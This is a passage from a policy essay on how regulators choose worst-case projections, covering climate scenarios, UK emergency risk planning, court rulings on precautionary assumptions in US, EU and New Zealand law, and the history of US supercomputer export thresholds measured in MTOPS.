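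A 2020 commentary on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, accepted dropping the label "business as usual" but described the change as not very substantive. The label does affect the threshold a regulator sets, though it may not matter for physics, since a simulation gives the same result whatever its name. An official who thinks RCP8.5 is the expected future will add a safety margin to it, while one who knows it is an extreme may decide that it already includes one.

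### The scenarios for the next IPCC report

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the climate simulations that the IPCC assesses. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the seven scenarios for its seventh round, CMIP7, consider the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible. They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy, and recent emissions.

The new top scenario, High, assumes that governments roll back climate policies and stop cooperating, and that the cost of renewable energy falls more slowly. Modellers were told to make its emissions "as high as plausible". By 2100 they are about a third above today's, and the preliminary estimate of warming is almost 3.5 °C. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, the consortium of modelling teams, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate responds more strongly than expected.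 Van Vuuren and colleagues insist that High is not business as usual. Another scenario, Medium, extends current policies, but they don't call that one the most likely either.

The political scientist Roger Pielke, a persistent critic of the older scenarios, calculates that projected emissions in the High scenario are less than half those in SSP5-8.5. High's projected emissions also fell by about a fifth between its first and final versions, so "as high as plausible" evidently left a lot of room for judgement. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, objects that a small group of mainly American and European scientists is issuing the scenarios without formally evaluating their plausibility.

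Van Vuuren and colleagues had an advisory group of about 80 people and took outside comments on several drafts. But they agree that plausibility is subjective, and they decline to give probabilities because the available methods involve judgements that their colleagues don't widely share. They say only that the extreme scenarios are probably less likely than the ones in the middle. An agency that bases its rule on High will therefore lack a probability for it, as agencies that used RCP8.5 did.

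Opinions about the upper limit already differ. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast substitute for full climate models, treats SSP3-7.0, the next scenario below SSP5-8.5, as also rather implausible unless governments reverse their policies. The High scenario assumes that they do.

### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticises federal agencies for using the climate scenario RCP8.5. The order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal by the end of the century than estimates of recoverable reserves allow. It also objects to a worst-case projection for whales that a federal appeals court had rejected. A White House fact sheet accuses agencies of using RCP8.5 to justify policies that hamper the American energy industry.

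Much of the scientific criticism is sound, and climate researchers made it first. But the order describes agencies as using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is a legitimate use of a worst case. Hausfather and Peters objected to presenting it as the likely outcome. The argument about reserves is also weaker than it looks, because reserves include only known deposits that companies can extract at current prices. Even the new High scenario involves burning considerably more fossil fuel than total reserves, but Van Vuuren and colleagues still consider it possible because estimates of all deposits, including undiscovered and currently unprofitable ones, are much larger.

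The law firm Akin's *Restoring Gold Standard Science (Trump EO Tracker)* (2025) notes that agencies had 30 days to start following the executive order's rules on scientific data. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* (2025), agencies must be open about the assumptions behind their scenarios and how likely those scenarios are. This is close to what Schneider wanted in the debate over scenario probabilities. Since the scientists who design the scenarios won't assign probabilities, someone in government will have to. Critics fear that political appointees will do it. The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science* reports that more than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a letter against the order, which lets appointees "correct" federal scientific findings.

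The order changes how federal agencies handle science but doesn't set or cancel any threshold. New Jersey lowered its building height two months later, but its department is a state agency and gave other reasons for the change.

### Why a sea-level rule may keep a high number

Emissions are only one source of uncertainty in sea-level projections. Assuming less warming lowered New Jersey's 83rd-percentile projection for 2100 by 0.7 feet, but the state's newer scientific panel found that rapid ice loss could raise the top of its range by the same amount with no change in emissions.

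A milder pathway also delays some sea-level rise instead of preventing it. In California's figures, the High scenario reaches 6.6 feet in 2100 and the Intermediate reaches 6.1 feet in 2150. The owner of a port with no closing date will need defences of roughly the same height in both cases, but about 50 years later in the milder one. CMIP7's design calls for modellers to run every scenario to at least 2150 and extend at least two to 2500, partly to support research on ice sheets and sea level.

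An agency can therefore have good reasons to keep its old number, but keeping it when projections fall means accepting less risk than before. If New Jersey had accepted the lower warming scenario and kept the 5 feet, its own projections, with the same normal curve as before, would have put 5 feet at about the 92nd percentile instead of the 82nd. The implied cost ratio would have risen from a little over 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1. That ratio might be right for a hospital, but the state would have had to justify applying it to every house on the shore.

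### The reasonable worst case

British governments plan for emergencies using a list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact, and outside experts review the result, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

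An internal method document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence specifies a "challenging yet plausible" scenario. For accidents and natural hazards, the scenario should generally have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The document requires a worst case for every risk so that ministers don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Nichols and Zeckhauser had the same concern about chemicals, because assessors exaggerate the risks of some more than others.

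The method doesn't fix a percentile, so it only partly solves that problem. The 2026 register gives its pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, a 5–25% chance within five years, while some other scenarios have less than a 0.2% chance. Some of that difference arises because some events are rarer, but departments can also choose how extreme a scenario to use. Planners at least get a likelihood with the scenario, which they don't get with California's High scenario.

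Even so, people can easily attach the likelihood to the wrong event. In a 2018 briefing, the health department told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance each year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting three pandemics in the 20th century, so it was the chance of any pandemic, mild or severe. Multiplying the two figures gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is too high unless every pandemic is as bad as the worst case.

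### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, lists reliance on a single scenario as the first of five major flaws in British risk assessment. Before Covid-19, the government had only two worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease.

| Assessment | Deaths, pandemic flu | Deaths, other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
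| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The figures for other diseases came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which never became a pandemic. The expert committee behind them had called such an event "likely" and "probable", but said it couldn't yet estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. Planners therefore had a very high figure for flu and a very low one for everything else, and the Inquiry found that they hadn't properly considered what a pandemic of another disease would require.

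The high flu figure also led to less protection than its size suggests. It was an estimate of deaths without countermeasures, so officials treated the deaths as inevitable and planned to cope with them instead of stopping the disease from spreading. A higher projection leads to a taller sea wall, but it improves an emergency plan only if someone uses it to decide what to buy or build.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving from single worst cases to a wider range of scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, gives similar advice and also recommends putting less weight on likelihood. Estimates of likelihood are often unreliable, so governments should avoid ranking risks by them too precisely. But they still need to consider likelihood, because otherwise they would have no reason to spend more on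 pandemics than on asteroids.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the secretariat didn't have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. The 2022 assessment added more general pandemic scenarios, and the 2026 guide now includes planning for an unknown "disease X". But UKHSA, the national health security agency, still creates one reasonable worst case for each risk in its own assessment.

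### Habit and available data

Habit and the supply of data are the best-supported causes of high projections. Modellers ran the highest pathway more often than the others, new scenarios take years to reach planners, and, according to Hammond's testimony, a lack of staff kept one government to a single scenario. England has also kept its H++ sea-level figure since 2009, although scientists have reviewed it. None of this reflects a preference for caution, since the same habits would have given planners low figures if modellers had found a low pathway more useful.

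### Blame after disasters

Officials face harsher consequences for underestimating a risk than for overestimating it. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer gave a worst case of about 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, and about 460 people died. An outcome far below the worst case doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. MPs later complained that the government's communication had led to sensationalised reporting, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, but they agreed that the figure was useful to emergency responders. After Covid-19, by contrast, a public inquiry held the health department and the Cabinet Office secretariat responsible for a "fundamental error". After Fukushima, a citizens' panel forced a criminal trial of former TEPCO executives whom prosecutors had declined to charge.

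A reasonable worst case can protect officials as well as the public. If the disaster is no worse than the scenario, they can point to their plan, and if it is worse, they can argue that nobody could reasonably have expected it. Several witnesses and departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too unusual to foresee. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

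This is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that any official raised a figure to avoid blame, and some evidence suggests the opposite. The British health department had good reason to fear an epidemic and still used a scenario with 200 deaths. At TEPCO, fear of lawsuits helped keep the defences low. Fear of blame seems to make officials more cautious mainly about dangers that the public already expects them to handle.

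### Duties of caution and larger budgets

Legal duties can directly lead regulators to use higher projections. The US fisheries agency used its worst-case projection for right whales partly because it believed that endangered-species law gave the animals the benefit of the doubt. The appeals court rejected this approach. The agency stated this reason itself, so the evidence is stronger than a guess about its motives, but it is a single case. Official guidance can have the same effect without a statute. England's guidance assumes that a house lasts at least a century, which leads to higher projections of heavy rain.

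The idea that agencies exaggerate dangers to win larger budgets has the weakest support. British departments assess their own risks, so they could exaggerate them. In Northern Ireland, however, the health department warned in its 2018/19 risk register that poor planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency. The Inquiry heard that too little was done about this because the department lacked resources, so the warning had not brought in enough money. The Environment Agency could justify more spending on English sea defences by designing for H++, but it usually tells authorities to leave H++ out of the design and the economic case. Neither example rules out exaggeration elsewhere. A better test would compare an agency's risk estimates before and after its funding came to depend on them.

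## How far do courts let an agency assume the worst?

An agency that deliberately picks a high projection may have to defend it in court. Judges decide whether the statute lets the agency lean towards caution and whether the agency gave adequate reasons, but they rarely decide whether the projection is correct. The clearest recent American ruling is about whales and lobster fishing.

### The right whale case

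Under the Endangered Species Act, the National Marine Fisheries Service must write a "biological opinion" determining whether each federally licensed fishery is "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species, using the "best scientific and commercial data available". Ginsburg (2023), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, describes how the Service did this for the lobster fishery and the North Atlantic right whale, a species with 368 animals left.

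From 2010 to 2018 the Service knew of two right whale deaths from entanglement in American fishing gear. That count was almost certainly too low, because nobody could trace most entanglements to a country, and the Service believed that people find fewer than half of the carcasses. It assigned half of the untraced deaths and half of the undiscovered ones to US fisheries, and concluded that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries kill about 46 right whales a decade, some twenty times the documented rate.

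The Service then projected the whale population over 50 years, using worst-case values wherever the data were uncertain. It admitted that the model "very likely" overestimated the chance of decline. It still found no jeopardy, but only because it assumed new restrictions would cut deaths in federal fisheries almost to zero by 2030. The first set of restrictions, on ropes, traps and fishing seasons, would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years. When commenters called the assumptions pessimistic, the Service replied that it had to give the species "the benefit of the doubt". It took that phrase from a 1979 conference report, the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attach to a bill.

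The lobstermen won on appeal in June 2023. The court held that this part of the Act forbids only actions that will more likely than not jeopardise a species. It relied on the word "likely", which Congress added in 1979, when a standard legal dictionary defined it as "probable". The earlier text had required agencies not to jeopardise a species at all, and in 1978 the Supreme Court had used it to stop a $100 million dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Ginsburg took the new wording as a sign that Congress did not want uncertainty to halt economic activity.

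Ginsburg also compared the Act with the Clean Air Act, which tells the EPA to set air standards with "an adequate margin of safety". In a 1980 case about airborne lead, the same court had held that those words let the EPA err on the side of caution. Congress evidently knew how to ask for caution and had not done so for whales. Ginsburg cited Sunstein's article on precaution and added that every option has its own worst case, since closing a fishery could destroy thousands of jobs.

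The court also gave two narrower grounds for its ruling. The Service had wrongly believed that the law required its approach, and it had said the opposite in 2019 without later acknowledging the change. But the court made clear that it would have ruled the same way without them.

The court did not decide whether splitting the deaths evenly was reasonable. The judges might have upheld the split, but they couldn't tell what the Service would have chosen without its general policy of favouring the whale. A court can therefore reject a defensible number because of the agency's reason for choosing it. The court struck down the biological opinion for lobster and Jonah crab, but left the fishing restrictions in force while the Service reconsidered them.

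Like any percentile, the "more likely than not" test implies a cost ratio. A threshold of 50% is right only if wrongly allowing a fishery costs as much as wrongly restricting it. Someone who considers the loss of a species nine times worse than an unnecessary restriction would act at 10%. (The legal test protects whales a little more than this suggests, because "jeopardy" means an appreciable cut in the chance of survival, not extinction itself.)

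### Did Congress want caution?

Allan (2024) argues in *Turning Tides* that the court ignored what Congress said it was doing. According to the 1979 conference report, the new wording only brought the Act into line with existing practice, and the Act "continues to give the benefit of the doubt to the species". Ginsburg answers that legislators vote on the text of a bill, not on the report. That view is common among American judges today, but the opinion also relies on history when it infers a purpose from the change of wording, and it is awkward to do that while dismissing the negotiators' explanation of the same change.

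Allan also fears that the ruling will stop agencies from using predictive models. This seems exaggerated, because Ginsburg wrote that courts will defer to predictions made with accepted scientific methods. The opinion is weaker on cases where no reasoned prediction is possible. The agency must then disregard the possible harm, which amounts to assuming that the harm is zero, the most optimistic assumption available. The court's reason was that the agency's own regulations covered only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur".

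The Service and its sister agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, argued in the Federal Register in April 2024 that the court had rejected only a legal presumption in favour of the species, and had left them free to fill gaps in the data with models and expert judgement. They also pointed out that the statute requires agencies to "insure" that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a species, and that the Supreme Court has defined "insure" as "to make certain".

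Suppose two equally credible population models put the chance of jeopardy at 30% and 60%. The average is 45%, so jeopardy is not likely, but an agency with a duty to "insure" that it is not likely could reasonably say that it hasn't made certain of this. This is a better argument for caution than the conference report, because the word "insure" is in the Act. Ginsburg's opinion doesn't discuss what the word means.

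### The Rice's whale opinion

Bosshardt, in *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, predicted that litigants would use the ruling widely because it treats a precautionary presumption as generally improper unless a statute provides for one. Louisiana and the oil industry soon used it to challenge a 2025 biological opinion on the Rice's whale, a species of about 51 animals in the Gulf of Mexico. They won in the Western District of Louisiana in January 2026, in *State of Louisiana v. National Marine Fisheries Service*.

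In its draft, the Service had started from a single whale that a cargo ship killed in 2009. It assumed that people find 5% of carcasses, so it counted the one carcass as 20 deaths over 23 years, or 0.87 a year. It then attributed 21% of the risk to oil and gas vessels, the higher of two estimates. That gave 0.18 deaths a year, or about eight over 45 years, which the Service rounded up to nine.

An expert for the industry assumed that the seven carcasses found in those years were likewise 5% of all deaths. That gave 140 deaths, which she called highly implausible for so small a population. Her objection is weaker if calves replaced some of the dead, but 140 deaths would still mean that about 12% of the whales died every year, and as many calves would have to survive to keep the population steady. The government replied that a longer record, 22 carcasses in 67 years, gave a similar death rate,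 which it considered reasonable.

The judge, James Cain, found that the Service had relied on a chain of worst-case assumptions and ruled that it had broken the law. The Service also weakened its case by continuing to use an estimate of nine deaths after a later calculation, which allowed for whales avoiding ships, had lowered it to six. The same compounding problem arises in cancer regulation.

The Service appealed the ruling in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fisheries Service Appeals Order to Redo Study on Gulf Species* (2026). Cain rescinded the order about a week later because the government had exempted Gulf oil and gas activities from the Act, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After 'God Squad' Action* (2026) reports.

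Courts also reject assessments that are too optimistic. The 2025 opinion replaced one that a Maryland court had rejected in 2024 for the opposite error. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the earlier opinion's faults, which included underestimating the risk of oil spills and using whale numbers from before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

### Three rulings that gave agencies more room

In its 1980 Benzene decision, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace exposure limit that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that before setting a limit, the agency must show that a significant risk is more likely than not.

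That resembles the test in the whale case, but here it applies to whether a risk is significant, and a risk can be significant even when the harm is improbable. Stevens suggested that a one in a thousand chance of death might well qualify and that one in a billion clearly would not. The agency could also interpret the cancer data using conservative assumptions that reputable scientists supported, erring toward too much protection rather than too little. In 1987 the agency again adopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical risk assessment.

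Agencies that want deference on a forecast usually cite *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), as the Service did in the whale case. The Supreme Court upheld an optimistic assumption in that case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It also noted that the assumption of zero release was one entry in a table of environmental effects that was cautious overall. By that reasoning, judges should look at the combined estimate before objecting to a single input, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended for chemicals.

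In *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the fisheries agency's use of climate projections to 2100. The agency had listed a population of bearded seals as threatened because the sea ice they depend on was shrinking. A species is threatened if it is "likely" to become endangered within the "foreseeable future". Alaska and the oil industry argued that ice projections beyond 2050 were speculative. The court accepted the projections because the agency had been open that they became less certain further into the future and had a reasonable method for dealing with that uncertainty.

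Ginsburg cites this case for its definition of "likely" as more likely than not, so the two courts agree on what the word means. They reached different results because forecasting far ahead is different from choosing a high quantile of the forecast range. An agency can look 85 years ahead and still report the outcome it considers most probable.

### Worst cases in environmental reviews

A duty to study a worst case is much weaker than a duty to plan for one. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a regulation requiring agencies to include a worst-case analysis and indicate the worst case's probability when important information was missing and was too costly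 or impossible to obtain.

Courts enforced this duty strictly in the early 1980s, in cases about an oil port in Texas and herbicide spraying in Oregon. Agencies complained that an analyst can always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to say what information was missing and evaluate the foreseeable effects with generally accepted scientific methods. Those effects still included low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on pure conjecture.

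An appeals court nevertheless ordered a worst-case analysis for a ski resort in Washington State that might harm a herd of mule deer. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order. It held that the Act had never required such an analysis, and that the Council had good reason to drop its worst-case rule, which overemphasised highly speculative harms. Ginsburg quotes the Court's reasoning about speculative harms against the whale model. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1986 rule still required agencies to analyse improbable catastrophes if there was evidence for them, while the whale ruling excludes effects that an agency cannot predict. In 2025, the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 rule.

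### Hazard lines on the Kapiti Coast

In 2012 the council of Kapiti Coast, a district north of Wellington in New Zealand, published lines showing how far the shore might erode within 50 and 100 years. The lines crossed about 1,800 properties. The council added them to the official land reports that buyers obtain before a purchase, and owners feared their homes would lose value. One couple, the Weirs, took the council to the High Court.

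In December 2013, the judge ruled that the council could not withhold a credible scientific assessment from buyers, however cautious it was, because New Zealand law requires these reports to disclose "potential erosion" known to the council. But the judge criticised the council for presenting the assessment as a bare line on a map. The line suggested more certainty than the science supported, and buyers needed a fair explanation of the cautious assumptions behind it.

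The council also wanted to use the lines in its district plan, where they would have restricted building. In 2014 an independent panel of experts found them not robust enough for that purpose, and the council withdrew them. Under the national coastal policy, councils had to take a precautionary approach, but also to use the best available information on the "likely" effects of climate change. A worst-case line fits that wording much less well than it fits the word "potential" in a disclosure law.

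### Hypothetical risk in the European Union

European Union law expressly includes a precautionary principle, which Ginsburg could not find in the Endangered Species Act, but EU courts still limit what an agency may assume. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Regulators feared that it would breed resistant bacteria that could spread to people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued to overturn the ban.

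In case T-13/99 (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available at the time must adequately support the claim of risk, but they don't have to be conclusive. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, because no one can prove that a product is completely safe.

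Pfizer still lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate danger. The court allowed the political institutions to depart from that advice because they gave reasons based on other scientific evidence, and it treated the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. A high-end scenario without a stated probability could probably pass this test if it were based on a known mechanism, such as the collapse of an ice shelf, but probably not if it were chosen only because nobody can rule it out.

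### What *Loper Bright* changes

From 1984 to 2024, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. In the whale case, the Service relied on a version of this doctrine when it argued that the Act's silence about uncertain data left the choice to the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case involving the same agency. Courts now look for a statute's "single best interpretation" (National Law Review, *FWS and NMFS Rescind Endangered Species Act Regulatory Definition of 'Harm'*, 2026).

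Judges therefore decide for themselves how much caution a word like "likely" allows, and their decisions don't always favour industry. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that agencies may not limit their analysis to effects that are "reasonably certain to occur", because this is a stricter test than "likely". *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the court restored the older, broader definition of effects. The decision undermines Ginsburg's instruction to disregard effects that an agency cannot predict, because that instruction relied on the same phrase.

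*Loper Bright* mostly doesn't change how courts review scientific judgements. Judges must still defer to an agency's factual findings, and a statute can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Elrod (2026), in *Louisiana Shrimp Association v. Lutnick*, upheld a rule that requires larger shrimp boats to install escape hatches for turtles, and quoted the "frontiers of science" passage from *Baltimore Gas*. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. An agency defending a high projection is now better off if it can present the projection as a scientific finding rather than an interpretation of the law.

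### Statutory wording and the choice of quantile

| Words of the law | What the agency may do | Case |
|---|---|---|
| "Not likely to jeopardize" | Use the most probable outcome, without favouring the species | *Maine Lobstermen's* (2023) |
| "Likely" within the "foreseeable future" | Rely on projections to 2100 if it explains their limits | *Pritzker* (2016) |
| "Most adequately assures" that no worker's health suffers | Read the data cautiously once it has shown a significant risk | Benzene (1980) |
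| "Adequate margin of safety" | Err deliberately on the safe side | Airborne lead (1980) |
| "Potential erosion" | Disclose a cautious projection if it describes it fairly | Kapiti Coast (2013) |

As a working rule, the wording of the statute largely decides which quantile an agency may use. "Likely" keeps it close to the median. "Adequate margin of safety" allows a higher quantile but doesn't specify whether that is the 70th or the 99th, so the agency still has to justify its figure. "Best available" limits which evidence an agency may use more than which part of the range. The phrase appears in both the whale statute and the benzene statute, yet the two courts differed on cautious assumptions because of the words around it. The counties challenging New Jersey's flood rule raise a similar question when they argue that the department exceeded its powers.

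A legislature that sets the number itself avoids most of the scrutiny an agency would face. American courts review ordinary economic legislation only for a rational basis, and the Supreme Court held in a 1993 cable television case that legislators may rely on reasonable speculation without evidence. Courts also accept that any numerical line will separate people who are nearly alike, which is especially helpful in defending a coverage threshold. EU courts are stricter, but they usually overturn a legislative choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. The training-compute figure in the EU's AI Act has that protection because it is in the Act itself, though the Commission can change it and would have to defend the new figure. Courts review a law much more strictly if it burdens a constitutional right such as free speech.

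Congress used this freedom in the whale dispute. In December 2022, while the lobstermen's appeal was pending, it declared in a spending act that the existing fishing restrictions were sufficient until the end of 2028. This took only a majority and the president's signature, whereas an agency would have needed a population model and a defence of every assumption in it to reach the same conclusion.

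## How did earlier limits based on forecasts of computing power turn out?

Courts rarely overturn a number written into a statute, but a number that describes computers can go out of date within a few years. Two older kinds of rule have depended on forecasts of computing power. From 1991 to 2006, the United States used a coverage threshold, a speed limit measured in a unit called MTOPS, to decide which computers its companies could export freely. Cryptographers use forecasts of attackers' computers to set a protection threshold, the minimum length of an encryption key.

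### A speed limit for exports

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because rival states could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales, and the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that they replaced the list with a performance threshold in June 1991. Any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more counted as a supercomputer, and most foreign buyers had to accept security conditions.

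MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, measures a machine's speed, unlike training compute, which is a total. Engineers calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the speed of each processing element and the length of the numbers it handled, without running any program.

The limit soon covered machines that people didn't think of as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained that the company's new workstations exceeded the limit. The administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS, but the talks with Japan produced a limit of only 1,500. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

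### The Stanford method

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study by Goodman's team at Stanford University to give the next limit a sounder basis. The team argued that export controls make sense only if some important military problems require fast computers, some hostile countries can work on those problems, and governments can keep track of the machines. The team's method uses these conditions to derive a range of possible limits.

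The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't control, or of the fastest one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. Goodman and colleagues judged controllability from features such as a machine's size, the number sold, the number of dealers, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

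The upper bound is based on the computing power military users need. The team asked engineers for the slowest machine on which they could still do each job usefully, and looked up its rating. Among the tasks that needed more than the lower bound, a group in weapons research started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, started at about 10,000. A limit above those figures would remove controls on the computers needed for those tasks.

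Officials could then choose a threshold between the bounds. A cautious government would stay near the lower bound and control everything it could. One that cared more about trade could set the threshold just below the computing power needed for the next group of military tasks, especially if many civilian customers wanted machines between those two levels.

This suits a coverage threshold, because a limit below the lower bound burdens exporters without denying anyone a computer. But the team's own forecast left little room for a limit between the two bounds. The lower bound would pass the research tasks at 7,000 MTOPS by 1997 and the military operations at 10,000 MTOPS before 2000. The upper bound could also fall, because better algorithms let engineers do the same job on a slower machine. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least every twelve months and warned that controls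 would become much less effective in the long term.

### Seven changes in eight years

The first two figures below are the official definition of a supercomputer. The others are the maximum speeds of computers that American companies could sell to civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia without an individual licence.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Agreed with Japan, published in the Federal Register on 6 February 1992 |
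| February 1994 | 1,500 | Published on 24 February |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Published on 25 January, with 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Announced, with 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Announced |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Announced, for civilian and military buyers alike |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Published on 19 January |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Announced |

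*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes most of these steps, and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives the details for 2001. The limit rose from 195 to 190,000, an increase of nearly a thousandfold, or about one doubling a year.

The government kept the limit at 7,000 for three and a half years, although the study behind it had forecast that such machines would be impossible to control by 1997 and had recommended annual reviews. The government then raised the limit five times in 30 months.

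The 1996 rules also made exporters responsible for checking whether a buyer was military. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office). A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers exported without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

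### The 1998 defence act

Congress responded to such sales in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which it passed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. American officials also had to visit each of these computers after delivery.

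The president could raise the notification level of 2,000 only by sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. The justification had to cover whether other countries sold computers in the new range, every significant military use for them, and the effect on national security. Changes to the licensing limit required no such wait. In August 2000, for example, the president raised the licensing limit to 28,000 with immediate effect, but companies had to keep giving notice of sales above 12,500 until the following February.

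When computer speeds double every year, a six-month wait before a new threshold takes effect leaves it about 30% too low. Congress later shortened the delay, and the threshold published on 19 January 2001 took effect after 60 days. If the law had not allowed increases, it would soon have covered ordinary computers. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000.

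The inspections went badly too. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 were outstanding, some for machines no longer fast enough to control. China's government decided when the inspections could take place.

### What the auditors found

GAO objected in 1998 that Goodman's team had offered no data showing that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The team had not calculated the cost of controlling them, and its cut-offs were vague. For instance, it thought a model became hard to track once between 200 and several thousand units had been sold. Officials also couldn't explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when their own study put the lower bound at 4,000 or more.

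The dispute was partly about the meaning of "available". GAO asked whether China or Russia could buy equally fast computers from foreign sellers, and found that they mostly could not. The Commerce Department called this a Cold War question, arguing that American machines were on sale in so many places that some would reach those countries anyway. GAO was right that nobody had measured this leakage, but its own test could not have detected any because it covered only foreign sellers.

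Neither side could say how much harm the exports would do, because the government had little information on which countries could put fast computers to military use. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) found that controls were still workable but much weaker than before. It had become difficult to name a vital application that was within a hostile country's abilities and needed a computer that governments could still control.

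The 1995 study's forecast was reasonable for single machines. It predicted that the lower bound would be above 16,000 MTOPS before 2000, and in August 2000 the government expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available early the next year. The forecast was much less accurate for clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that by May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. Goodman's team had admitted that it considered clusters only minimally.

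The president's reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but left out how fast they had become. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was slightly above the 26,000 that manufacturers predicted for their next machines. GAO also counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, of which the August report covered 22. Of the 172, 47 ran in the range between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS that the government was releasing.

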